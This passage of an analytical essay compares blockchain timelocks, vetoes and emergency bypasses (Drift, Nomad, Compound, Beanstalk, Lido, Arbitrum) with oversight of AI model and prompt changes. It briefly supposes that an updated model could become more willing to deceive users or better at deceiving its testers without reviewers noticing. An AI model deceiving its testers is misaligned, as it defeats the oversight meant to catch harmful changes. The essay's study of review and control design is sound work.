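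Drift may have had a proper delay until a few days earlier. Range's *Inside the Drift exploit* reports that on March 27, after a change in the council's membership, Drift moved its powers to a new multisig with no timelock, removing a delay of typically 24 to 72 hours. BlockSec describes the same move but doesn't mention an earlier delay, so this detail rests on Range. If Range is right, a routine change of personnel removed the main protection. Under OpenZeppelin's design, the move itself would have had to wait out the old delay, which would have given users some notice. They would still have had to see that the new owner had no timelock, which is easy to miss in an announcement that appears to report only a new address.

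BlockSec argues that a timelock would have given people time to find and block the takeover. That seems likely, because a transfer of all administrative power to an unknown address is about the easiest change to recognize. But someone with the power to cancel the transfer would have had to be watching. BlockSec and Range also sell security services, so they have some interest in concluding that better monitoring would have helped.

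Drift drew the same lesson. Its *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) makes timelocks on sensitive operations a condition of reopening. In an earlier update, Drift said it would pair them with real-time alerts and disable durable nonces for all signers.

A safeguard at Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, did delay a little of the stolen money, holding two of the thieves' transfers until late July. The transfers were worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's own list of losses, or just under 2% of the total.

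The contract for UPCX, a payments project, delayed withdrawals by administrators for seven days, but an upgrade could replace the code that enforced the delay, and a single wallet controlled every upgrade. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), an attacker who had taken over this wallet changed the withdrawal function and moved 18.4 million tokens in one transaction. The delay would have worked only if upgrades also had to wait at least seven days.

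### Kinto and Nomad: faults outside the lock

A timelock delays only the upgrades that go through it. The Kinto incident of July 2025, which cost $1.55 million, involved one that did not. According to OWASP, attackers searched for newly launched proxies whose developers had not finished setting them up, completed the setup themselves and left a backdoor. Months later they used it to replace the code and create new tokens. A timelock on the team's own upgrades could not have delayed this change, and reviewers had no announcement to read. OWASP describes a wider campaign of the same kind in 2025, with losses of more than $10 million, and says that the backdoors had escaped audits.

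If developers don't set a proxy contract's administrator promptly after launch, someone else may be able to take control of it. Wang and colleagues found 187 proxies with this delay, which in one case on Ethereum lasted 4,210 blocks, or about 14 hours. A reviewer who wants to rely on a timelock therefore has to check who else could have gained control before the timelock became the owner.

Nomad was a bridge, a program that lets people move tokens from one blockchain to another. In June 2022 its developers made a routine upgrade that set one value to zero during setup, which made the bridge accept messages that nobody had proved to be genuine. On August 1 people discovered that they could withdraw money that wasn't theirs, and they took about $190 million using several hundred addresses.

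The Nomad fault was in public view for nearly six weeks before anyone used it, and if any defender saw it, they didn't get it fixed. A timelock of one or two weeks would have ended with the fault still in place. The example in the last section assumed a mean of 5 days to find a fault, which would give reviewers a better than 99.9% chance of finding it within 40 days. Nomad suggests that some faults take far longer to find than a simple average implies, though one case can't disprove the assumption, especially one that is famous because it went badly.

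Nomad's fault was in a setup value, as was Ronin's two years later, when a new variable stayed at zero after an upgrade. Announcements that include the new code but not its starting values, as in Porter's proxy design, would not reveal such faults.

### The upgrades that nobody hears about

These incidents can't show how often delays work, because people write reports about losses. Compound's Proposal 62 and Beanstalk are well known because they led to losses. In 2021, the repair for Proposal 62 had to wait out the full delay, and in 2022, an emergency rule let a large majority skip most of Beanstalk's delay. If a team member notices a wrong address on the second day of a timelock and cancels the upgrade, usually nobody is harmed and the event never enters an incident database.

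A database of losses could greatly understate how often timelocks work, because it leaves out the thefts they prevent. If thieves scheduled 100 malicious upgrades behind timelocks and cancellers stopped 90, the database would list the ten failures and none of the 90 successes. It would also miss the thieves who saw a long delay and chose another target.

Researchers could do better by counting cancelled changes, which OpenZeppelin's timelock records in the public log. The log entry gives no reason, and many cancellations probably correct a typing error or reflect a change of plan. Researchers would therefore have to compare each cancelled change with what the team did next, and do the same for a sample of upgrades that had no delay. Without that comparison, a list of failures can show how a delay fails but not how often. Madhwal and colleagues use incidents at Compound, Aave and MakerDAO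 to illustrate how safeguards behave under pressure, and make no claim about frequency.

### From contract code to model weights

Several of these lessons apply to AI with little change. If reviewers approve a model by the hash of its weights file, the software should check the hash again when it loads the model. That check would have stopped the replacement at Tornado Cash. Any company that reorganizes can lose a delay, as Drift may have. If a safety committee must wait two weeks before it releases a model, and the company then moves that decision to a new team, the wait can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. An announcement also has to cover the model's configuration, for the same reason that setup values mattered at Nomad and Ronin.

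Changes to a language model's weights are harder to interpret than changes to a contract's code. Anyone who compared the two versions of SafeMoon's code could see the extra character, and anyone who knew the programming language could say what it did. Further training can alter a large share of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and a reviewer could not tell from a list of the differences that the new model is more willing to deceive its users. Wang and colleagues could search thousands of upgrades for code that sends a contract's whole balance to one address, but reviewers have no equally dependable pattern to look for in weights.

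Running the same call on the same contract with the same stored data also gives the same result, so a reviewer can test an upgrade on a copy of the blockchain and see which balances would change. A model can be run on test questions, but there are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and its answer to the same question may vary. A week of clean tests on a model is therefore weaker evidence than a week in which competent people read a contract and found nothing, though the Nomad case shows that even a clean contract review can be wrong.

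Outsiders also have less access to the strongest AI models than to smart contracts. Anyone can read the code of every contract on Ethereum, and some people do so hoping to earn a reward for finding a fault. AI companies keep the weights of these models private, partly to prevent theft, so the only reviewers are those the company lets in. A depositor who distrusts an upgrade can withdraw their money before the delay ends, but a badly behaved model could harm people who were never its customers and have nothing to withdraw.

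The record of contract upgrades applies more closely to changes in an AI agent's code or instruction file, because reviewers can compare the exact text before and after. Code behaves much like a contract. Instructions are less predictable, since a person can read a new line in seconds and still be unsure how the model will act on it.

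## Who should be told of a change, and who should be able to stop it?

Ethereum makes every scheduled change public, but an AI developer has to decide what to announce, whom to tell, and whose objections can stop a change. Reviewers can object only to what they can see, and those who see a problem but cannot stop the change can only complain or leave.

### What an announcement lets outsiders check

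A developer can publish a hash of the new version, the full change, a description in plain language, or the results of tests.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What the outsider can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | With access to the file, whether the version that goes live is the one announced | What the change does |
| The full change | What differs from the old version, and how the new one behaves in the outsider's own tests | Whether the developer is really running this version |
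| A plain description | Whether the stated purpose is acceptable | Whether the description is true and complete |
| Test results | Whether the reported scores meet a standard | How the system behaves outside the tests, and whether the developer left out bad results |

A hash is most useful when a developer publishes it with the test results for that model or files it with an auditor. The auditor can later confirm that a file is the same model and repeat the tests.

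A hash is a poor way to hide the contents of a short file. If the change is one line in an email agent's instructions, someone could guess fifty likely edits, hash each one and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it publishes the text.

The full change to an instruction file may be a single line, and reviewers learn more from reading it than from anything else. When the change is to a model's weights, reviewers need to be able to run the new model more than they need a copy of the file. Most other people will read only the description, as the Tornado Cash voters seem to have done, so someone independent should check that it matches the change.

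### Grok's prompts and Apple's software log

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before each conversation. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without authorization. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that the edit had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

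This gives outsiders the full text, but xAI did not promise to wait for their comments before using a new prompt, and nothing ensures that the published text matches what Grok receives. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested that it automate the update whenever it put a new prompt into use. The post's title refers to a report that a more expensive version of Grok hid its prompt, though Willison later added that this might have been a display error and that outsiders couldn't tell for sure.

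Apple ties the public record to the running software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company enters a fingerprint of each software release in a public log, and nobody can later remove an entry without detection. Each server has to prove which software it is running, using keys held in its hardware. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. A similar check on Grok's prompt would have forced whoever edited it to leave a public record first.

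The log does not give outsiders time to object. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it releases a relevant update. Phones require only that a release be logged, so it could handle requests for weeks before researchers can read it. Outsiders also cannot block a release. In 2026 Apple extended the system to computers owned by Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* stresses that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices trust only software Apple has approved.

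*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds that proving which software is running does not prove that it is free of flaws or backdoors. The log probably works mainly as a deterrent, because a company has good reason not to hide anything in a release if it knows researchers will be able to read every release and it pays them for what they find.

### What publication costs

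If a developer publishes a model's weights, competitors can copy the model and anyone can try to strip out its safeguards. Prompts are less valuable, and companies differ on whether to publish them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic published the prompts for its website and mobile apps, but not for its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. xAI published Grok's after the May incident, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their most advanced systems. Anthropic and xAI kept competing after publishing, which suggests that trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a whole prompt. It may be a better reason to withhold parts, and Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

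Announcing a repair can be dangerous because an attacker can compare the old version with the announced one, find the flaw and exploit it while the delay keeps the old version running. A longer delay gives both reviewers and attackers more time.

A developer can reduce this risk by disclosing in stages. It first publishes a hash and a vague description, then shows the full change to a few reviewers in confidence, and releases the rest once the repair is live. The public can then use the hash to check that the reviewers saw the version that went into use. The public learns the details too late to object before the change takes effect, so any check before then depends on what the reviewers were able to do.

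### A delay and someone to use it

Madhwal and colleagues argue that a timelock helps most when people can detect the problem and somebody has the authority to cancel, veto or pause the change before the delay ends. They base this on the rules of DAOs such as Compound and Nouns. A delay can help even if nobody can cancel the change. It gave Compound's members two days to bargain over Proposal 289, and it gives depositors time to withdraw.

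They also warn that each new veto holder is another center of power. Members need to know what the holder may block, for how long, and whether an ordinary vote can remove the holder. Many DAOs give such powers to a small committee, often called a security council. Lido lets its depositors delay a change themselves.

### How Lido's depositors can slow a change

Lido stakes its users' ether, which means locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for interest. Users receive a token, stETH, for their deposit. Holders of another token, LDO, vote on changes to the program, so they could approve one that harms depositors who had no say. A short fixed delay would not protect depositors well, because Ethereum releases staked ether through a single queue and large withdrawals can take weeks or months. Lido's *Dual Governance* describes a system, in use since July 4, 2025, that lengthens the delay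 when more depositors object.

After LDO holders approve a change, it waits three days plus a one-day technical buffer, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*. Depositors who object can lock their stETH in a contract, where it stays staked. If they lock less than 1% of all stETH, the change can go ahead after the four days.

Once they have locked 1%, the system blocks the change for at least five days. The delay then grows in proportion to the amount locked, up to 45 days at 10%. If s is the percentage locked, from 1 to 10, the delay in days is

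D(s) = 5 + 40 × (s − 1) / 9

Locking 5.5% therefore gives 25 days, during which LDO holders can cancel the change and objectors can take their tokens back. If neither side gives way and the objectors have locked less than 10%, more depositors can join them during a closing stage of up to three days. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* notes that pending changes can then go through during a short "cooldown", even if the objectors still have more than 1% locked.

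If the objectors have 10% locked when the delay ends, a "rage quit" begins. No change covered by the system can take effect until the program has turned all the locked tokens back into ether. Objectors can no longer change their minds, and they must wait another 60 to 180 days to collect the ether. Ordinary withdrawals don't have this extra wait. After the objectors have left, the change can take effect for everyone who stayed.

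So the depositors can't overrule the vote, but they can make it slow and expensive for LDO holders to insist on the result. In *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, on Lido's forum, a participant asked whether one unhappy depositor could hold up a useful change. The answer was that even the shortest extra delay requires locking 1% of all deposits. This requirement discourages trivial objections, but it also gives rich depositors more power than poor ones. People who hold stETH through an exchange can't object until they move it to their own wallet.

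The design also depends on somebody noticing within four days. According to Lido's *LIP-28*, two teams tested the settings and found that the system held up well "provided stETH holders act within the defined timelines". Some decisions, such as how to manage the treasury, don't go through this system. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains that a committee of outsiders can also force a blocked change through after a long deadlock.

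Lido had other safeguards before this one, including a promise to have every code change audited. Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* points out that these were agreements among the current LDO holders, so they could not protect against an outsider who took over the DAO. An AI company's voluntary promise to listen to an evaluator has the same weakness, because new managers could drop it.

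An AI developer could copy the sliding delay. For instance, one evaluator's objection might add a week to a two-week wait, and objections from three might add a month. Users' objections would be harder to count, because a person or an AI agent could open a thousand free accounts and object from each of them, whereas nobody can lock the same stETH token twice. Counting only paying customers would make that expensive, but it would exclude users who don't pay.

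### Who is protected by the right to leave?

Exit protects people who have something to withdraw, such as Lido's depositors, but not outsiders whom an AI system harms. Suppose the owner of the email agent lets the seven days pass, and the agent starts writing to strangers without asking. The strangers received no notice of the edit and have no account to close.

Strangers harmed by a change may be able to sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim has to prove what caused it. A public record of which version was running on which day would make the cause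 easier to prove. But to prevent the harm, someone has to be able to object on the strangers' behalf before the change takes effect.

Leaving also doesn't help users who want to keep the old version. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were upset. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others had come to think of it as a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get it back, and the company restored it within a week.

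These users had no formal veto. They succeeded partly because OpenAI risked losing subscribers and partly because it still ran the model for outside developers, which made it easy to restore. Free users did not get it back. In February 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, despite protests. A notice period in August would at least have let the company hear the complaints before it made the change.

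The episode is also a reason to be cautious about letting users decide. In April 2025 OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and in August some of the people who wanted the model back missed its warmth. Users quickly notice a change of tone, but they are much less likely to notice that a model has become better at deceiving its testers.

### Choosing a veto holder for AI

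The developer's board of directors can order any test, see any document, and stop a change within hours. But a late release costs the company money, and directors usually learn about a model from the managers who want to release it. A chief executive who helps choose the directors can weaken the board's oversight further without breaking any rule.

An outside evaluator is more independent, but what it knows depends on what the developer lets it see. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the law require every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Lifland (2026) supports the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. This access would give evaluators much of the information they otherwise lack, and they could work quickly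 because they would already be in the building. The main danger is capture. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, and evaluators who work beside the staff every day may come to share their assumptions. It would help if someone other than the company assigned the evaluators and a common fund paid them.

A regulator can act for people who aren't customers, and a developer can't simply ignore it. But it will usually know less about the model than the developer or an embedded evaluator, and it may take weeks to reach a decision. Companies can influence it by lobbying or hiring its staff, and politicians can use it to help or punish a particular firm.

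Users know how a change affects them and don't depend on the developer for their pay. The GPT-4o protest shows that they can act quickly when they care. But they lack both the access and the expertise to find hidden faults, and a campaign could use many fake accounts to pose as users.

An evaluator with an employee's access seems best placed to find a fault, and a regulator best placed to insist on a repair. How many bad changes they stop depends heavily on whether each can cancel a change alone. Suppose the evaluator would stop 60% of bad changes and the regulator 50%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would stop 80% if either could cancel a change alone, but only 30% if both had to agree.

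Separate vetoes also block more good changes. If the evaluator and the regulator each wrongly cancel 5% of good changes, together they cancel almost 10%. The invented figures probably overstate how well the pair would work, since a regulator who relies on the evaluator's report will miss whatever the evaluator missed.

One compromise is to let the evaluator block a change immediately for a short time, perhaps two weeks, and require the regulator to confirm any longer block. The evaluator can then act without waiting for the regulator, and a mistaken objection delays the change by only about two weeks.

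### Should silence count as consent?

The best argument for letting a change go ahead when nobody objects is that few people take part in decisions, even when they can. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, votes cast on recent proposals came to about 4.3% of all tokens. If every change needed support from most holders, almost nothing would pass, including repairs.

Lido's dual governance took effect with yes votes from 5.35% of all LDO. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reported that the proposal narrowly exceeded the required 50 million tokens, although almost nobody voted against it. Treating silence as consent also saves reviewers from having to approve hundreds of trivial edits.

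The same turnout figures support the opposing view. If 95% of people don't respond to anything, we can learn very little about one change from their silence on it. They may have been busy, missed the announcement, or assumed somebody else was checking.

How reassuring silence is depends on whether anyone looked. Suppose 10% of changes are bad, and a reviewer who reads a bad change objects nine times in ten but never objects to a good one. Let r be the probability that the reviewer reads the change at all. If no objection comes, the probability that the change is bad is

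0.1 × (1 − 0.9r) / [0.1 × (1 − 0.9r) + 0.9]

If the reviewer always reads the change, this is 1.1%, so silence is strong evidence. If the reviewer reads it only one time in twenty, the figure is 9.6%, barely below the 10% that applied before the announcement.

A rule could require a named reviewer to confirm that they have read a change, but not to approve it. If the reviewer doesn't confirm by a set date, the change would go to a substitute and the review period would restart. An absent reviewer would then not block the change permanently or be treated as having no objection. Some reviewers would still confirm without reading, so the developer or regulator could occasionally test them by submitting a change with a deliberate fault.

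Silence still does not count as consent from people who never received the announcement, such as the strangers in the email case. For them, the rule is acceptable only if a reviewer who looks after their interests has read the change.

### Two uses of government power in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.

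Law firms disagree about when the 30 days end. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) say the period runs until the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* says it runs until public release. On the first reading, selected companies could be using a model before the public can.

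The order gives the government an early look but no right to stop the release. Taft quotes a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". King & Spalding also cites a statement in which the White House described oversight of AI models as overreach and said the government was not conducting it.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, a directive under export control rules that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Anthropic may have had no quick way to do this, which would explain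 why it cut off everyone.

Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, Outlook Business reported in *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). It then lifted the controls entirely, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

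The executive order provided for a review period but no veto. The export controls worked as a veto, but officials imposed them without a review period, after customers had begun to rely on the models, and gave those customers no exit window. The government cited national security, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the restrictions. Other developers could not learn from the episode what would get their own models blocked or released.

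A law could define the administrative process for blocking a model by naming the official who decides, the evidence that counts, the time allowed, the steps that would end a block and the court that hears an appeal. Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block releases, training and internal use when the risk to the public is unacceptable, subject to a "well-defined administrative process". After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, but the public would benefit too. If officials had to give written reasons, the public could more easily tell whether they blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they had quarreled with its maker. The public could also see when officials had reviewed a dangerous model and let it through.

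Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because so little is known about how to measure the risks. That is probably right, and no statute can specify a test score that settles every case. A process can still require officials to explain their judgment, in secret to a court if necessary, and can make a block lapse after a set time unless they renew it.

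The law would also have to specify whether a model can go ahead or must keep waiting if officials miss their deadline. If the agency is small and overworked, that default might apply in more cases than officials decide.

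## When should an emergency allow the delay to be skipped?

An emergency bypass lets urgent repairs skip the delay, but a thief who can meet its conditions can use it too. Compound, a program on Ethereum, needed an urgent repair in 2021 and had no bypass. In 2022, an attacker used the emergency bypass in Beanstalk, another Ethereum program, to steal all its funds.

### Compound: nobody could turn off the payments

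Compound rewards lenders and borrowers with its own token, COMP. Proposal 62 changed how Compound divided these rewards and took effect on September 30, 2021, according to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug*. A mistake in the new code let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Nobody had stopped the proposal as it went through Compound's usual process.

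The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users soon claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million. Robert Leshner, founder of the company that built Compound, said nobody had the controls to disable the payments and any change would take seven days. Compound's pause role didn't cover the payments. Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, all that the contract had held. Someone then topped up the contract from a larger reserve, and the amount at risk rose to 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed, But Two-Day Wait Remains*.

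Voters approved a repair on October 7, and the timelock delayed it for two more days. According to Compound's newsletter, users returned 163,000 COMP and kept about 200,000, while 130,000 never left the contract. At the price used for the $150 million estimate, the tokens users kept were worth about $60 million.

A power to switch off the payments could have saved much of this without allowing rushed code changes. Tally's newsletter discussed shortening the delay instead, on the grounds that a few large holders controlled the votes in many DAOs, which made a hostile takeover less likely. Six months later, someone used borrowed votes to take over Beanstalk.

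### Beanstalk: an emergency route for anyone with the votes

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Its emergency route let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after 24 hours (Halborn's *Explained*) instead of the normal seven days (LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*).

An attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets and waited a day. On April 17, 2022, the attacker took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because it must be repaid within the same transaction. The loan was for more than a billion dollars, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. The attacker used it to acquire over two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms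 Exploit*.

Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the vote, whereas an ordinary timelock starts after it. Anyone watching during the delay would have seen a proposal with little support, and once it had a majority, there was no time to act before the money was taken.

Veridise blames the way Beanstalk counted votes. Beanstalk measured each person's voting power at the moment of the decision, so tokens bought with a loan a second earlier counted as much as tokens held for a year. Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk, identified the same weakness but said the code in use differed from the code it had reviewed. The developers disputed that account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. The code checked only the votes and the time elapsed, so nobody had to show that there was an emergency.

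### What does each day of waiting cost?

The earlier formula for the chance of stopping a bad change can be extended to include the cost of holding up repairs. Let p be the chance that a change is bad, and H the harm it does if it takes effect. Let r be the chance that a change is an urgent repair, and h the harm from each day the repair waits. With a delay of D days, the average loss per change is

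expected loss = pH(1 − qF(D − b)) + rhD

The first term is the harm from bad changes that get through, and the second is the harm from delaying repairs. As before, reviewers take a mean of 5 days to find a fault, b is 1 day and q is 0.8. Suppose one change in 100 is bad and does 1,000 units of harm, and one in ten is an urgent repair.

| Harm per day of delaying a repair (h) | Best delay | Expected loss at that delay | Expected loss with no delay |
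|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 4.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 days | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10 | None | 10 | 10 |

When h is 10, even the best delay above zero, a little over three days, results in slightly more harm than no delay, and a 15-day delay raises the harm to 17.5. Delays stop being worthwhile at about h = 9. So if urgent repairs are ten times as common as bad changes, and each day without a repair does about 1% as much harm as a bad change, a single delay for everything isn't worth having.

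The best delay also depends on how common urgent repairs are. About 23% of the classified changes in the study by Qasse and colleagues seemed to fix a vulnerability. If all of those were urgent, the best delay with h = 1 would fall from 15 days to about 11.

A bypass allows repairs to go ahead at once while other changes wait. Suppose it clears every repair but also lets through a share s of the bad changes. Then

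expected loss = pH[s + (1 − s)(1 − qF(D − b))]

With a 15-day delay for everything else, the results are as follows.

| Share of bad changes that slip through the bypass | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| One in ten | 3.2 |
| One in five | 4.0 |
| Half | 6.2 |

When h is 1, the bypass is worth having only if it lets through fewer than about a fifth of bad changes, because a plain 15-day delay reduces the loss to 4. When h is 10, even a bypass that lets through half of them is much better than abolishing the delay.

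However, s depends on who is making the bad changes. Developers who make an honest mistake in a routine upgrade have no reason to call it an emergency, so few of those mistakes would go through the bypass. A thief will take the quickest route available, so for deliberate attacks s will be close to 1 if the thief can meet the bypass's conditions, as Beanstalk's attacker could with a loan. Otherwise, it will be close to 0.

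The formula also assumes that every repair works. A team that writes a repair overnight may introduce a new fault, and skipping the delay removes the time others could have used to find it.

A pause avoids some of this risk because it lowers h, the daily harm. If switching off the faulty function cuts h from 10 to 1, counting the inconvenience to users, the repair can wait 15 days like any other change. The expected loss then falls from 10 to about 4, and nobody needs the power to change code immediately.

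### How to limit an emergency power

Most emergency councils work under a combination of limits.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The council can pause or cancel but not change anything | Someone rushing in hostile code | The pause may not cover the faulty part, as at Compound |
| A large majority has to agree | Abuse by one member or with one stolen key | Too few members respond in time, or a thief deceives several |
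| The bypass covers one named change | Unrelated changes passing during a crisis | The fault may need a wider repair |
| The measure lapses unless voters approve it | A temporary measure becoming permanent | Some of its effects may be irreversible |
| The power ends on a set date | A council outlasting its purpose | The power may lapse just when people need it |
| The council has to publish its reasons | Action for undisclosed motives | The reasons come too late to prevent a mistake |

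ENS, which gives Ethereum addresses readable names, combines several of these. According to ENS DAO's documentation, any four of its council's eight members can cancel a proposal that threatens the DAO, but the council can't propose or amend anything. The DAO created the council because voter turnout was low relative to the size of the treasury. The first council's power lasted two years, after which anyone could permanently disable it.

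That power was due to end on July 24, 2026. According to the renewal proposal on Tally, the original threat hadn't changed. The proposal also included a new contract in which only a vote of the whole DAO could extend the term, so that the council couldn't prolong its own power. But the founder blocked the renewal, and a month of argument followed over who should hold the veto, as The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reported. ENS (2026) announced on July 20, four days before the deadline, that the DAO had approved a new council.

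As intended, expiry forced the members to decide again whether they wanted a council and who should sit on it. But because of a quarrel, it also nearly left the treasury unprotected. An earlier deadline for the renewal vote would have made that less likely.

### Arbitrum's freeze of stolen funds

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Its Security Council has 12 elected members, and any nine can change the network's software with no delay. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows this only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in one of the DAO's networks. The council must then publish a full report explaining why the action was justified.

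Nine members can also approve routine upgrades without a vote, but those upgrades still go through the waiting periods. This gives the council a faster route for ordinary maintenance, so it doesn't need to call that work an emergency. Token holders can reduce or abolish the council's powers, but the process takes at least 42 days, which is too slow to stop an abuse already under way.

In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate project, and left part of it on Arbitrum. The council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, to an address the thieves didn't control. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the move to 11:26 p.m. Eastern on April 21, but it must have happened a day earlier, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on April 21.

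The council did much more than pause something, although people called its action a freeze. It upgraded a contract on Ethereum to add a function that could send transactions in another person's name. It used the function to transfer the thieves' ether and then restored the old code, all in one step. Robby Greenfield, commenting on the foundation's report, pointed out that the technique isn't limited to stolen money, so nine people could use it to move anyone's funds.

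It's also doubtful that the theft met the constitution's test. The thieves had exploited a weakness in Kelp's systems, and Arbitrum was working normally. The words "such as" leave room for other kinds of emergency. But the foundation explained in its report only how the council had moved the ether, not why the case qualified. Several commenters who supported the freeze asked for published criteria, and one asked whether the authorities had requested the freeze.

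A public vote beforehand would have defeated the purpose, because a week's notice would have let the thieves move the ether. Investigators had linked them to North Korea, and Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that developed Arbitrum, said that "the second the DAO is consulted, that essentially means North Korea is consulted", as Circlo reported. This is a good reason to act first, but the criteria could still have been public all along, because thieves learn little from a rule that lets the council freeze stolen funds.

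### Who has to act to end an emergency measure?

The council let token holders decide whether to release the ether, which took much longer. On May 1, a law firm served a restraining notice on behalf of people with court judgments against North Korea and Iran. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a court later allowed the DAO to vote and transfer the ether. Arbitrum Foundation's *26 May, 2026* (2026) shows that the binding vote ran until May 28, more than five weeks after the freeze. After a successful vote, the waiting periods add about 18 days.

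Britain's "made affirmative" instruments lapse unless Parliament approves them, whereas Arbitrum's frozen funds stay frozen until token holders vote to release them. If too few vote, an owner could be unable to recover money that everyone agrees is theirs.

On October 30, the council used the same technique again, this time on funds stolen from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Binance asked for the return of 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by early December the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favor, above the minimum turnout of 150 million. With 7% fewer votes, it would have missed that minimum even if no one had opposed it.

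Releasing the funds automatically would be worse if it returned them to the thieves. A better rule might require the council to confirm the freeze every month and publish its reasons, while a court or neutral arbitrator decides who owns the money. Low turnout alone then couldn't settle the matter.

### A narrow repair and an open-ended block

In May 2026 the council dealt with a flaw in Arbitrum's own timelock contract. Anyone could have sent a message that stripped the DAO's voting system of its right to schedule upgrades. The message would have waited in a queue for seven days before taking effect, and the council could have restored the right afterward.

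The repair blocked only that one message. A complete correction was left for a later upgrade, where more people could review it. The May report, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), says the repair needed no outside audit because it added only one check. The council learned of the flaw early on May 22 and executed the repair about 66 hours later. So even a council that can act with no delay may need almost three days to prepare and sign a change.

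In 2024 the council had secretly handled a more dangerous flaw. It affected Stylus, a feature that lets developers write smart contracts in more programming languages. The foundation gave the people who run the network a repaired program but withheld the source code, so that attackers couldn't easily work out the flaw. The council also prepared to pause all Stylus contracts in case somebody did, but never had to, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*.

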